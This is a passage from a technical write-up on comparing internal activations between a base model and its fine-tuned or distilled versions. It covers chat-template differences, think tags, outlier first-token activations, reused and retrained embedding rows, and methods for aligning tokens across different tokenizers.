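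The equation also assumes that both models rotate their vectors at the same speeds, which are controlled by a setting called rope_theta. Its value is 1,000,000 both in the configuration of Qwen2.5-7B on Hugging Face and in a converted copy of the distilled 32B model there. Checking the value for each pair is worthwhile, particularly for the 7B distilled model, because its parent is the mathematics model and not the general one. If the values differ, the two models can give different attention weights to the same text at the same positions, even where their learned weights match.

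### The last position before the reply

Researchers often record the activation at the last position of the prompt, because the model uses this vector to choose the first token of its reply. After the last layer, the score for a token t is

$$\text{score}(t) = w_t \cdot \text{norm}\big(h^{L}(x,p)\big)$$

where $w_t$ is the token's row in the unembedding and "norm" is a final rescaling. If two models are about to write different tokens, their last vectors have to differ in the upper layers.

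In Qwen2.5's format, the next token is the start of an answer, perhaps "Paris". In the first distilled format, it should be the opening think tag, so the vector has to give that tag a high score. The vector also reflects whether the model will think at all, since DeepSeek found that its R1 models sometimes skip thinking. In the second format, the tag is already in the prompt, so the vector has to predict the first word of the reasoning.

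A direction that looks like "reasoning" at the last position may therefore mostly reflect a prediction of the next token. The difference between the models is real, because training taught the distilled model to reason before it answers. But finding that one model is about to reason and the other is about to answer adds nothing that wasn't clear from the template, and it doesn't show that they represent the question differently.

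The two distilled formats make this easier to see because they are identical up to the assistant marker. With the same weights, the first seven activations are the same under both templates. The second template only adds two vectors, and index −1 selects the last of them.

Qwen3's thinking switch has the same property. In Hugging Face's extract from the template, the empty think block comes at the end of the prompt, so the activations at the system prompt and the question must be the same with thinking on and off. Researchers can test their code by comparing the vectors at the question between the two modes. If the vectors differ by more than rounding error, something else in the input has also changed.

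After an empty think block, the last position of the prompt predicts the start of an answer, much as in Qwen2.5's format. But the closing tag in an empty block is a poor match for one that follows real reasoning. Both are the same token with the same embedding, but only the second can attend to earlier reasoning, possibly thousands of tokens of it.

An empty think block doesn't stop a model from reasoning. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) tested Qwen3-8B on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems. With thinking on, the model solved 63% of them and wrote 11,394 tokens on average. With thinking off, it solved 24% but still wrote 4,062 tokens. In one example, it left the block empty and then used phrases such as "wait" in the visible answer, as reasoning models do when they reconsider a step. For this reason, the study used another model, GPT-OSS-20B, to sort answers into those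 with no reasoning, those with reasoning inside the think block, and those with an empty block but reasoning in the answer. Someone who averages activations over answers written with thinking off to get a baseline without reasoning is likely to include a lot of reasoning.

### Very large activations at the first position

At the first position, an attention head can attend only to that position, so the activation there depends only on the first token's id and the model's weights. A given template starts every prompt with the same token. The difference between the two models' activations at this position is therefore the same vector for every prompt, and averaging over 10,000 prompts doesn't change it.

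The activation vector at the first token can also be unusually long. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained crosscoders on two pairs of models with different architectures: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B. Using 100 million pairs of middle-layer activations, they found that the Qwen model produced vectors up to ten times as long as the median, especially at the first token.

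In a nine-token prompt where the first vector has length 10 and the other eight have length 1, the first position would account for 100 of the total squared length of 108, or 93%. Even in a 100-token prompt, it would account for about half. Crosscoders are trained to reduce the squared error of their reconstructions, so without a correction, much of their training could go toward reconstructing a single position. The first position would also skew an average over positions.

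To stop one position from dominating, Jiralerspong and Bricken excluded from the training loss any vector more than twice as long as the median in its batch. They also scaled the activations by their median length, which a few extreme vectors barely affect. Dividing every vector by its own length, as Blasi Núñez and colleagues did, also prevents this, but it doesn't change the vectors' directions, so a constant difference in direction between two first tokens remains.

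Because the cutoff depends on a vector's length and not its position, it can remove unusual vectors elsewhere in the text and keep a first-position vector that falls below the limit. If a vector is over the limit in only one model, the two averages will cover different positions unless the researcher also drops the matching vector from the other model. Dropping the first position from the loss also doesn't stop later tokens from attending to it. Language models often direct a large share of their attention to the first token, a pattern called an attention sink, and changing that token can then affect the whole prompt.

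The study measured Qwen3-8B, so its figures may not hold for Qwen2.5 or the distilled models. Measuring the median length at each position in both models is quick and shows whether the figures hold for a given model pair and layer.

### A sequence marker in one model and a role marker in the other

The first tokens in the running example also serve different purposes. DeepSeek's begin-of-sentence marker appears once, at the start. Qwen2.5's start-of-turn marker begins every turn, including the first, so it appears three times in the prompt about Paris, before "system", "user" and "assistant". If the first of these has an outlier vector and the other two don't, averaging over all start-of-turn markers mixes two quite different kinds of activation.

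Matching tokens by role can then pair an outlier activation with an ordinary one. Suppose a researcher removes the system turn from Qwen2.5's input by hand, so that the user's turn comes first. Qwen2.5's start-of-turn marker is now at position 1, while the distilled model's user marker, which has the same role, is at position 2. The difference between their activations may come mostly from the larger norm at position 1.

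With plain text, the problem affects the content tokens, because the distilled model's tokenizer still adds its begin-of-sentence marker. If a passage starts with "Where", that word is at position 1 in Qwen2.5 and position 2 in the distilled model. Matching the two "Where" tokens aligns the text correctly, but it may again compare an outlier with an ordinary vector. This matters most for methods that rely on the first few tokens of each text.

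Keeping the begin-of-sentence marker in the distilled model's input and leaving out every pair in which either token is at position 1 is simpler than deleting the marker. In the plain-text example, this means discarding "Where" and starting the comparison at " is". Deleting the marker would line up the positions, but another token would then come first, probably with an outlier vector of its own, and the model would no longer receive the format its template produces.

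### Measurements of thinking on and off

Measuring the size of these effects cleanly would mean giving one model the same question twice, changing only the tag or the system prompt, and comparing activations at matched positions. Recent studies of reasoning models come close to this in some respects, but they usually change several things at once.

*Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) compares a model's two modes with a sparse autoencoder, which is like a crosscoder for a single model. Feature activations averaged about 9.0 and peaked at about 75 in thinking mode, compared with an average of about 11.7 and a peak of about 60 in non-thinking mode. The strongest feature also differed between modes.

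In thinking mode, the strongest feature had a value of 75.2 on easy tasks, 72.8 on medium ones and 73.9 on hard ones. The strongest feature in non-thinking mode changed only from 60.5 on easy tasks to 59.5 on hard ones. A feature that tracks reasoning effort might be expected to grow stronger on harder problems, but these stayed about the same, as they would if they responded to the format or to the mode in general. This makes a format effect plausible but doesn't prove one. Checking whether the feature is already active at the think tag, before the model has written any reasoning, would be a more direct test.

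*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) finds that turning on thinking mode can have opposite effects on different tasks. It compares the Qwen3-4B base model with the chat model in non-thinking and thinking modes, using StALT, a score that rises when the model's internal state changes more from step to step. On s1K-1.1, a collection of reasoning problems, the score rose from the base model to non-thinking mode and again to thinking mode. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the score was highest in non-thinking mode and fell back to the base model's level in thinking mode.

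The paper suggests that non-thinking mode packs the reasoning into fewer tokens, so each step changes more, while the longer thinking traces also include recalling facts and comparing options. This seems reasonable, but it means the result can't isolate the effect of the tag. Most of the activations come from text the model wrote after the tag, and this text differs between the modes in both length and content. On GPQA-Diamond, thinking mode nearly tripled the length of the output. In the comparison with the base model, the weights differ as well.

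Some researchers disable thinking to avoid the problem. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) does this when recording Qwen3-14B's activations at the last input token in every layer, arguing that thinking traces would confound the geometry of the hidden states. This is sensible for the study's analysis of written answers, but the traces come after the last input token and can't affect the activation there. At that position, disabling thinking matters only because Qwen3's template adds an empty think block to the prompt. The block is the same for every task, so it doesn't favour one task over another, but without a run in thinking mode the study can't show how much the block changes the activation.

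*Thinking Inertia* (2026) has the most useful design for isolating the effect, although it looks at behaviour rather than activations. It keeps the task and the request for a final answer fixed and varies only how strongly the setup encourages or suppresses thinking. One mode leaves thinking on, another switches it off, and a third switches it off but adds "Think step by step". Two more add instructions against explaining or reasoning, and the last starts the model's reply with "The answer is".

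None of these studies isolates how much a tag or system prompt alone shifts the activations, so their numbers can't be used to correct a comparison of two models. The six modes could provide that measurement if someone recorded activations along with the answers. In the first two modes, every vector up to the end of the shared prompt should be identical, which would confirm that the setup works. The researcher could then compare the vectors from which the model predicts its first new token. This comparison would still mix the effect of the tags with the effect of changing what the model has to predict next, but it would rule out differences in the weights, the question and the generated text.

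## How reused and retrained token embeddings shift activations

When fine-tuning changes a token's embedding row, the residual stream starts from a different vector wherever that token occurs. A researcher can measure this difference from the weights alone, but its effect on later activations is harder to predict.

### What happens to a changed row

Let t be the token id at position p, and let $E_A$ and $E_B$ be the two models' input tables. Before the first layer, the activation difference is

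$$\Delta^{0}(p) = E_B[t] - E_A[t] = d$$

If $F^{l}$ stands for everything that block l adds to the residual stream, the difference after L blocks is

$$\Delta^{L}(p) = d + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\big(F_B^{l}(p) - F_A^{l}(p)\big)$$

The blocks only add to the total, so d stays in the sum at every depth. But the other terms change as well, even if training altered only this row, because every block computes its output from a changed vector. The blocks may amplify d or partly cancel it. Subtracting d from a middle-layer difference therefore removes only the direct effect of the changed row and leaves the resulting changes in the blocks' outputs.

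The length of d is also a poor guide to the size of those reactions, because Qwen and Llama models rescale the vector to a standard length before each attention or feed-forward layer. If training doubles the length of a row but keeps its direction, d is as long as the original row, yet the first attention layer receives the same rescaled vector as before. If training instead turns a row of length 0.01 by a right angle, d is only 0.014 long, but the first layer receives a vector pointing in a very different direction. Rows for unused tokens are often this short, so a small d can accompany a large change in the first layer's input.

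A changed embedding row for a role marker can also shift the activations of later words through attention, as any other change to the prefix can.

Research on glitch tokens, vocabulary entries that make a model behave erratically, suggests that some tokens can shift activations substantially. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that an earlier study, GlitchProber, found significant deviations in attention patterns and intermediate-layer values for these tokens. GlitchProber compared different tokens within one model, so it doesn't show how much a retrained marker shifts activations between two models.

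### Four kinds of row

If a token's row is identical in both models, d is zero, and any difference at that position comes from the later layers or from earlier tokens. Rows can stay almost identical even when the developer trained the whole model. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, explain that when a model has separate input and output tables, the input row of a token missing from a training step can change only through weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at each step. The resulting d points in the opposite direction to the row and reflects no learning about the token.

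Some models use the same embedding table for input and output, which is called weight tying. Every row in the output table affects every prediction, so full fine-tuning of a tied model can change even the rows of tokens that never occur in the data.

Training can also continue on a row that was already in use. This is the case for ordinary words in the fine-tuning text, and roughly the case for id 151643, which ends a document in Qwen2.5 and a response in the distilled models. The other model looks up an earlier version of the vector and uses it for a similar purpose. Here d is a genuine effect of training, so it makes sense to include it in the comparison.

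Activations are harder to compare when a reserved or unused embedding row is given a new role. Id 151648 is the opening think tag in the distilled model and box_start in Qwen2.5. If box markers were rare in Qwen2.5's training text, its row may be close to noise, and the model may have no learned response to it. It isn't safe to assume they were rare, since Land and Bartolo often found that tokens they expected to be untrained, such as a mask marker, had been in the training data, probably because code repositories and guides mention them.

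Qwen2.5-Instruct used ids 151644 and 151645. If a researcher uses it as the reference instead of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the parent of the distilled 7B model, d also includes the difference between the two Qwen models' embedding rows.

Finally, a developer can enlarge the table and add a new row. The other model has no row for that id, so looking it up normally causes an error and d has no value. Whether a new token needs a new row depends on the spare space in the table. The example code in Hugging Face's *LoRA*, a guide to training adapters, adds two think tokens to Mistral-7B and enlarges the table only if it is too small. Qwen2.5-7B has 399 spare rows, so the same code would not enlarge its table. The two tokens would use spare rows, with whatever values the original training left there. If a script gave the same ids to the original Qwen2.5-7B, it would look up those old values without an error.

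### Where a new row starts

A new embedding row needs a starting value, and a bad one can ruin a model's output before any further training. John Hewitt's *Initializing New Word Embeddings for Pretrained Language Models* (2021) showed this by adding "Aragorn", "Frodo" and "Lothlorien" to GPT-2's vocabulary. At the time, Hugging Face's software filled new rows with small random numbers by default. Given the prompt "Dogs are great because they are", the enlarged model repeated "Aragorn", with an occasional "Frodo".

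The problem is in the output table. Let h be the last-layer vector, let $e_j$ be the output row for token j, and let Z be the sum of $\exp(h \cdot e_j)$ over the n old tokens. After the new token joins the vocabulary, the probability of an old token w becomes

$$p'(w) = \frac{p(w)}{1 + \exp(h \cdot e_{\text{new}})/Z}$$

A row of zeros gives the new token a score of 0, which adds exp(0) = 1 to the softmax sum. Some models give all their old tokens large negative scores, so the old tokens together add much less than 1 and the new token takes nearly all the probability. This doesn't happen in other models, including the large version of GPT-2.

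Hewitt solved this by setting the new row to the average of the existing ones. By Jensen's inequality, $\exp(h \cdot e_{\text{new}})$ is then at most Z/n, so the new token's probability can't exceed 1/(n+1), or about 0.002% for GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. He also fine-tuned four models after adding 100 words to each. Setting the new rows to the average plus a little noise sped up learning in three of them and made no difference in GPT-2 large, as expected from his explanation.

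Library defaults have moved in this direction. The function documented in PyTorch's *resize_token_embeddings*, part of the torchtune fine-tuning library, uses the average of all embeddings by default. Hugging Face's Transformers library has added a mean_resizing option based on the same idea. When selected existing rows are trained, each row starts from its current value by default, according to Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation*.

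The argument for averaging concerns the model's output, and an average row is not an especially meaningful input. If a developer sets both think tags to the exact average, with no noise, they start as the same vector. Unless training separates them, the later layers can distinguish the opening tag from the closing one only by the surrounding tokens. Although the parent has no row for the new token, a researcher who knows which default the developer used can compute the starting value from the parent's table and measure how far training moved the row.

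### Finding rows that training hardly touched

Before treating a reused id as a change of meaning, it's worth finding out whether the old row had any meaning. Land and Bartolo developed two tests for this. For models with separate tables, they measure the length of each input row. Weight decay pulls the rows of unseen tokens toward zero, so very short rows are likely to be under-trained. For tied models, they average the output rows of tokens known to be unused and compute each row's cosine distance from that average:

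$$u = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i \in T} E_i, \qquad \text{distance}(t) = 1 - \frac{E_t \cdot u}{\|E_t\|\,\|u\|}$$

Here T is the set of known unused ids. The test works because unused tokens are never the right prediction, so training pushes all their output rows in much the same direction. For Qwen2.5-7B's output table, the ids beyond the last named token are a convenient choice of T.

To confirm the candidates, Land and Bartolo prompted each model to repeat a token and checked whether its probability stayed below 1%. Because OLMo v1.7's training data is public, they also compared the tests with real token counts for that model and found strong correlations. Of the 191 tokens that OLMo failed to repeat when prompted, 175 were among the 2% they had flagged from the weights, which is good evidence for the method, at least in that model.

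Under-trained tokens were common in the Qwen family. In Qwen1.5-32B, Land and Bartolo tested 2,966 candidates and confirmed 2,450 as under-trained. These made up about 1.6% of the vocabulary, compared with 0.1% to 1% in most models. Qwen2.5 was trained differently, so its numbers may differ.

The tests depend on how a developer trained the model. The first version of OLMo was trained without weight decay, so its unused input rows did not shrink toward zero. Markers that occur only in the input can also have output rows that look unused, even though their input rows are well trained. This could happen with Qwen's start-of-turn marker if the model was never trained to predict it. When the input and output tables are separate, it is therefore better to check the input table.

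Later researchers kept the basic idea or replaced it with tests of model behavior. *MUTANT* (2025) adds dummy tokens that never occur in the training data, which gives a clean reference for one-billion-parameter models with tied embeddings. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes GlitchHunter, which looks for dense clusters of unusual embeddings, and GlitchMiner, which searches for tokens that make the model's next prediction as uncertain as possible.

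*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested every token in ten models by asking each model to repeat it, spell it and count its characters. It labelled 29,451 of Qwen3.8-27B's 248,320 tokens (11.86%) as glitch tokens. That is far above Land and Bartolo's rates, but the definition is much broader and can include a word that the model has seen millions of times but whose letters it fails to count. The length and distance tests are more informative for deciding whether an old embedding row had a use.

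### Frozen embeddings under low-rank adapters

In many fine-tuned models, the embedding rows can't have changed because the developers never trained them. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and adds the product of two small trainable matrices to selected weight matrices. According to Hugging Face's guide, developers typically apply it only to the attention blocks. The adapter's configuration file, adapter_config.json, shows which parts of the model could change.

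| Setting | Input rows that training can change |
|---|---|
| target_modules lists only attention or feed-forward matrices | none |
| target_modules includes embed_tokens | all, but only along a few shared directions |
| modules_to_save includes embed_tokens | all, without that limit |
| trainable_token_indices lists certain ids | only those ids |

The small matrices cause the limit on the second line. With a rank of 32, every row's change is a combination of the same 32 directions, so the d vectors for a think tag and an ordinary word may overlap more than they would after full fine-tuning.

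This check is quick for one public adapter for the distilled 1.5B model, whose configuration lists seven attention and feed-forward matrices and no other modules to train or save. The weights file is 74 MB, too small to hold a copy of the embedding table, which would take more than 400 MB. Comparing this adapter with the distilled model it was trained on would therefore give d = 0 for every token. If a developer has merged an adapter into the model and deleted the configuration, the researcher can compare the embedding tables directly.

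Developers sometimes freeze embedding rows by accident. In the forum thread *Special tokens & Embeddings requries grad?*, a user added special tokens to a Gemma-2B model and trained it with LoRA, then found that the new rows hadn't changed and the model never produced the tokens. A frozen row still marks a position in the input with a fixed vector, and the trained layers can learn to respond to it. Freezing the embeddings therefore rules out a contribution from d but not a format effect.

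According to the guide, if a developer trains only the input table of a model with tied weights and leaves the option ensure_weight_tying off, the software treats the input and output tables as separate. The parent then has one shared table and the fine-tuned model has two different ones, so a researcher should check both.

### The same ids or the same text

When token ids have changed meaning, a researcher has to choose between giving both models the same ids and giving them the same text. The table shows the distilled models' prompt about Paris when Qwen2.5 receives the same ids. The prompt includes the opening think tag but not the final line break.

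| Token id | Distilled model | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 151646 | begin-of-sentence marker | object_ref_start |
| 151644 | user marker | start-of-turn marker |
| four text ids | "Where is Paris?" | "Where is Paris?" |
| 151645 | assistant marker | end-of-turn marker |
| 151648 | opening think tag | box_start |

The result is close to a Qwen turn. The question is between start-of-turn and end-of-turn markers, and only the word "user" and a line break are missing. But the outermost markers make no sense in a text-only chat, and nothing in Qwen2.5's instruction tuning would have taught the model to reason after box_start.

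Giving both models the same token ids keeps the positions aligned, and the equation for d applies exactly. This comparison measures how the change in weights, including the embedding rows, affects activations on a fixed sequence of ids. But at the think tag, it compares a tag with a box marker, and this mismatch also affects later positions.

Giving both models the same text avoids this mismatch. Qwen2.5 then receives the tag as ordinary tokens, such as a bracket and the word "think", and has probably learned something about them from code and web pages. However, the distilled model has one vector for the tag while Qwen2.5 has several, none of which is an exact counterpart.

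Typing a special token's text doesn't always produce that token. Mistral AI explains in its documentation that its control tokens exist only as ids, so that users can't insert one by typing it. Such a tokenizer splits a typed marker into ordinary tokens, even for a model that uses that marker as a control token.

Splitting a token can also change behavior when the weights and the text stay the same. In an example from Tang and colleagues, one model took the single glitch token "fortawesome" for a fort-building game but correctly described an icon library when given "fort awesome". They fixed an average of 85.10% of glitch tokens across the ten models by replacing them with other ids that spell the same text. Splitting also caused failures when they deleted the rules that build glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B. The normal token "Infrastructure" broke into three pieces, and the model failed their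 tests on it. In all, 6.48% of the model's normal tokens stopped passing.

These tests measure behavior, not activations, but they show that the same characters don't guarantee an equivalent input. For questions about content tokens, it is often best to leave the think tag out of both inputs or record only positions before it. If the tag has to stay, running the comparison once with the same ids and once with the same text shows whether the result depends on which is matched.

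### Comparing rows and swapping them

The length ratio and cosine between a token's two rows can distinguish several of these cases. The interpretations below are rules of thumb based on how training changes rows.

| Cosine | Length in model B | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | same | unchanged row |
| 1 | slightly shorter | weight decay |
| a little below 1 | similar | more training in a similar role |
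| near 0 | much longer | almost unused row with a new role |
| near 0 | similar | trained row with a different role |

The meaning of "a little below 1" depends on the model pair. Computing the same two numbers for all ordinary tokens gives a baseline, and a marker stands out if its row moved much further than, say, 99% of theirs. Both tables should use the same numerical precision, since rounding in a compressed copy can make unchanged rows look slightly different.

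Lengths and cosines don't show how much a changed embedding row affects later layers. To test this, a researcher could swap the changed rows between the models and repeat the measurements. Tang and colleagues describe a related intervention, GlitchEdit, which edits the embedding rows of glitch tokens to repair one model. The swap proposed here would instead measure a difference between two models.

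Write h(r, w) for the activation at some layer and position when the marker rows come from model r and all other weights from model w. With the same ids throughout, the full difference splits into two parts:

$$\Delta = \big[h(B,B) - h(A,B)\big] + \big[h(A,B) - h(A,A)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the marker rows inside model B, and the second is the effect of everything else. The procedure has four steps:

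1. List the ids in the prompt whose rows changed, such as the role markers and the think tag.
2. Run both models normally and save the activations.
3. Run model B again with model A's rows for those ids. Replacing the vectors just before the first block is safer than editing the table, because in a tied model an edit would also change the output.
4. Repeat the swap in the other direction, with model B's rows in model A.

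Swapping in both directions is useful because the two swaps can give different estimates of the embeddings' effect. Model B's layers were trained with its own think-tag row, so their activations may change a lot when that row is replaced, while model A's may barely change when given B's row. The difference between the two estimates, h(B,B) − h(A,B) − h(B,A) + h(A,A), measures how much the effects of the rows and the other weights depend on each other. If it is large, no single number can describe how much of Δ came from the embeddings.

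The swap also needs a control, because any unfamiliar vector at the start of a prompt might disturb the model, particularly at the first token. Adding a random vector with the same norm as d shows how much disturbance comes from size alone. Swapping one token id at a time shows whether a single marker, perhaps begin-of-sentence, causes most of the effect.

A large effect from the swap would show that model B relies on its new rows, not that the result is an artifact. If replacing the think tag's row stops the distilled model from reasoning, DeepSeek's training put something important in that row. A small effect at the content tokens would be easier to interpret, because it would mean the changed rows explain little of the difference there.

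### Reading activations through a changed output table

Researchers often interpret an activation by multiplying it by the output table and listing the tokens with the highest scores. If training changed that table, the scores can differ even when the activations don't. Leaving out the final rescaling, and writing W for each model's output table, the difference in scores is

$$W_B h_B - W_A h_A = W_A(h_B - h_A) + (W_B - W_A)h_B$$

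The last term comes entirely from the table, so using one output table and one set of final rescaling weights for both models removes it. The parent's table is a natural choice, but the researcher then has to keep track of the token names, because a high score in row 151648 prints as box_start with Qwen's tokenizer and as a think tag with DeepSeek's. Repeating the reading with the other model's table is a simple check, and tokens that appear near the top both times are more trustworthy.

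Under Hewitt's equation, adding a token lowers the probability of every old token without changing any of their scores. A researcher who compares probabilities may therefore see a shift across the whole vocabulary caused by one added row. Comparing raw scores, or recalculating the probabilities over only the shared tokens, avoids this error.

Under-trained tokens can clutter these lists too. Their output rows point in a similar direction, so an activation difference along that direction would raise the scores of many of them at once. A list full of odd strings such as "$PostalCodesNL", one of the under-trained tokens that Land and Bartolo found in Qwen1.5, may reflect this shared direction rather than anything the model learned about the prompt.

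## Matching positions between two token sequences

Before subtracting one model's activations from another's, a researcher has to decide which tokens in the two inputs correspond. The usual ways are to count from the start of the prompt, count from the end, pick tokens by their role in the conversation, or match tokens that cover the same text. Each rule works for some inputs but gives meaningless pairs for others.

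| Rule | Safe when | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| fixed index from the start | both inputs have the same tokens up to that index | an added marker shifts every later pair |
| fixed index from the end | both inputs have the same tokens from that index onwards | a longer generation prompt shifts the pair |
| last content token | both inputs end the user's text with the same token | the token has merged with part of the template |
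| end of the user turn | both templates close the user's turn with a marker | one template has no such marker |
| last token before the reply | both models are about to write the same kind of text | one model is about to reason and the other to answer |
| matching spans of text | both inputs contain the same text | the text before the span differs |

"The same tokens" has to mean the same strings as well as the same ids, since DeepSeek gave several of Qwen's ids new meanings.

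### Counting from either end

The two versions of the distilled models' template are identical up to the assistant marker, so a researcher can compare those positions by index. In a chat, Qwen2.5 and a distilled model have no such shared prefix, because their first tokens differ. On plain text, the distilled model's extra begin-of-sentence marker moves every token one place later, so subtracting one from the distilled model's positions restores the match.

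When two tokenizers split words differently, shifting positions by a constant doesn't align the two sequences. The same problem occurs in distillation, which trains a student model to imitate the probabilities a teacher model gives to each token. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) illustrates it with a refusal that mentions ammonium nitrate. The teacher's tokenizer has one token for "ammonium", while the student's splits it into "ammon" and "ium". A distillation method called ULD pairs tokens by index, so every later pair covers different text, and the student's last tokens are left unpaired and dropped.

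Counting positions from the end works when two inputs differ only in their system prompt, because everything from the user's turn onwards lines up. It fails when the generation prompt has changed. For example, index −4 is the question mark under the newer distilled template but a line break in Qwen2.5's format.

Researchers can also match tokens by relative position. In one experiment, Blasi Núñez and colleagues read activations at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of each user prompt's length. These positions were comparable because the original model and its fine-tuned version split the prompt in the same way. Two different tokenizers might split a long number near the start into different numbers of tokens, so the halfway point could fall on a different word in each model.

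### Pairing tokens by role

For the question about Paris, the last content token is "?" in both formats. This is often the best single position to compare, because both models have processed the whole question but not the generation prompt.

The last token of the question needs checking because tokenizers can merge content with the template. Qwen's tokenizer can join punctuation to a following line break, so with plain "User:" and "Assistant:" labels the last token might contain both the question mark and a line break. The two chat formats prevent this by placing a special marker directly after the question. Merging can still happen at the start of the message, where Qwen2.5's template puts a line break before the user's text. If the text also begins with a line break, the two can become a single token. The distilled format has no line break there, so its first content token would be different.

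Qwen's end-of-turn marker has no match in the distilled format. The next marker in that format is the assistant marker, which is a poor substitute because it also opens the reply. Comparing activations at the last content token addresses nearly the same question and avoids this mismatch.

For a reasoning model, "the last token before the reply" can mean either the end of the prompt or the position after the closing think tag, where the model is about to write its answer. At the end of the prompt, the distilled model is about to write its reasoning, while Qwen2.5 is about to write its answer. After the think tag, both are about to answer, but the distilled model can also draw on its own reasoning. Neither position fully matches Qwen2.5's, so a paper should state which one it used.

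### Matching spans of text

A more general approach is to work from the text itself. Many tokenizers can give the range of characters that each token covers. Let $E_A$ be the set of character positions at which model A's tokens end, counted from the start of the shared text, and let $E_B$ be the same set for model B. The shared boundaries are

$$S = E_A \cap E_B$$

A span is the text between two neighbouring shared boundaries. The two models may split a span into different numbers of tokens, but both sets of tokens spell the same characters.

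If one tokenizer has a token for "1989" and the other splits it into "198" and "9", then $E_A$ is {4} and $E_B$ is {3, 4}. The only shared boundary is 4, so the whole year forms one span. *CSD* (2026), which proposes a distillation method for models with different tokenizers, labels each such span by its two token counts, so this one would be 1:2 or 2:1, depending on which model is the student. *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation* (2026) builds its spans the same way and has a strict version that trains only on 1:1 spans. A researcher with plenty of text can likewise compare activations only on 1:1 spans, which avoids having to choose how to combine several tokens.

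Qwen2.5 and the distilled models should split ordinary text identically, so all their groups should be 1:1 and the researcher only has to find where the content starts in each sequence. Without a system turn, "Where" is at position 4 in Qwen2.5's format and position 3 in the distilled one, so each content token in Qwen2.5 pairs with the distilled token one position lower. A group that isn't 1:1 indicates an error, perhaps the loading fault that deletes spaces.

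Spaces make character ranges harder to use with unrelated tokenizers. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) notes that tokenizers can attach a space to a neighbouring token and that some merges depend on context. Its method therefore goes through the text word by word and records which word each token belongs to. Tokens for whitespace at the start of the text are not assigned to any word, so they don't affect the first real word.

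Some distillation methods also accept approximate matches. *ACTD* (2026) pairs each token boundary with the nearest one in the other sequence while keeping their order. *Enhancing Cross-Tokenizer Knowledge Distillation with Contextual Dynamical Mapping* (2025) uses dynamic programming to search for the best overall alignment, taking into account how uncertain the model is at each token. Approximate pairs make sense when the alternative is losing training signal. They are riskier in an activation comparison, because a pair that covers slightly different text will produce a difference even if the models are identical.

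### The greedy alignment algorithm

Jiralerspong and Bricken needed matched activations for their crosscoders, which compared models from different families. Their algorithm compares decoded text directly and works through both sequences at once:

1. Place a pointer at the first token of each sequence.
2. Move each pointer past any special tokens and whitespace.
3. Decode the two tokens and normalize their text. If the results match, save both activations and move each pointer forward by one.
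4. If they don't match, treat each token as a window and widen the window with the shorter text by one token. Compare again, and keep widening until the texts match.
5. Save the activation at the last token of each window, and move both pointers past the windows.
6. If no windows match before the tokens run out, stop and return the pairs found so far.

In their example, model A has the single token "1989" and model B has "198" followed by "9". The algorithm first compares "1989" with "198", which don't match. Model B's window is shorter, so the algorithm adds "9" to it. Both windows now contain "1989", so the algorithm pairs the activation at model A's "1989" with the one at model B's "9" and discards the activation at "198".

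*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) extends the algorithm to four base models of about a billion parameters, each with its own tokenizer. At each step it widens the window with the shortest text, until all four match, and it also keeps the last token. Every match needs a boundary that all four tokenizers share, so windows can become wider than with two models.

The algorithm is unsuitable for two complete prompts in different chat formats. In Qwen2.5's format the word "user" is an ordinary token, so step 2 does not skip it. Without a system turn, the algorithm would compare "user" with "Where", the first content token in the distilled format. Windows that begin with these two words can't match, so the algorithm would widen them to the end and return no pairs. Running it separately on the text of each message avoids this.

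Step 2 also removes whitespace tokens that belong to the content. This hardly matters for prose, but in Python code indentation is part of the program, and the comparison would exclude any feature active on indentation tokens.

### How often the alignment fails

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the algorithm on 1,000 samples of web text and chats for each of their two model pairs.

| | Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B |
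|---|---|---|
| samples aligned | 992 (99.2%) | 991 (99.1%) |
| failures | 8 | 9 |
| failures in chat text | 7 | 7 |
| failures with special characters | 6 | 8 |

Chat-formatted text caused most of the failures. If half of the samples were chats, as in the crosscoders' training data, about 1.4% of chats failed for each pair, compared with 0.2% and 0.4% of web texts. These counts are small, but most comparisons of instruction-tuned models use chats.

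The characters involved included curly quotation marks, arrows, box-drawing symbols and emoji made of several parts. Computers store such characters as several bytes, and tokenizers can split those bytes in different places. A window that ends partway through a character can't be decoded into valid text for comparison. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) matches boundaries in bytes instead of decoded characters, which should prevent many of these failures as long as neither tokenizer rewrites characters before splitting them.

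A failed sample still contributes the pairs found before the failure, so only the later text is lost, which in a chat is likely to be the assistant's reply. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that the failures do little harm because their training set was large and similar content also occurs in samples that aligned. This is convincing for features about politics or copyright, which were their main findings, but less so for a feature about emoji or code formatting, or for a comparison that uses only 50 prompts.

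The success rate is also a poor measure of how many tokens the algorithm kept, because a sample counts as aligned even if the algorithm skipped many tokens or needed some very wide windows. *Contextual Dynamical Mapping*, the dynamic-programming method, reports much lower sequence alignment rates for earlier approaches across various tokenizer pairs, from around 30% to 90%, though it probably measures something stricter. Reporting the share of content tokens that were paired and the share of pairs that were 1:1 would describe the match better.

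### The last token or the average

Jiralerspong and Bricken keep the last token of each window, hoping that its activation captures the context of the whole window. Dravid and colleagues instead average the activations of all the tokens in a span.

There is a good argument for the last token in models with causal attention. At "9", model B has read the whole year, like model A at "1989", and both have to predict the text that follows it. At "198", model B does not yet know the year and has to predict "9", which model A never has to do. The average

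$$\bar{h}_B = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(h_B(\text{"198"}) + h_B(\text{"9"})\big)$$

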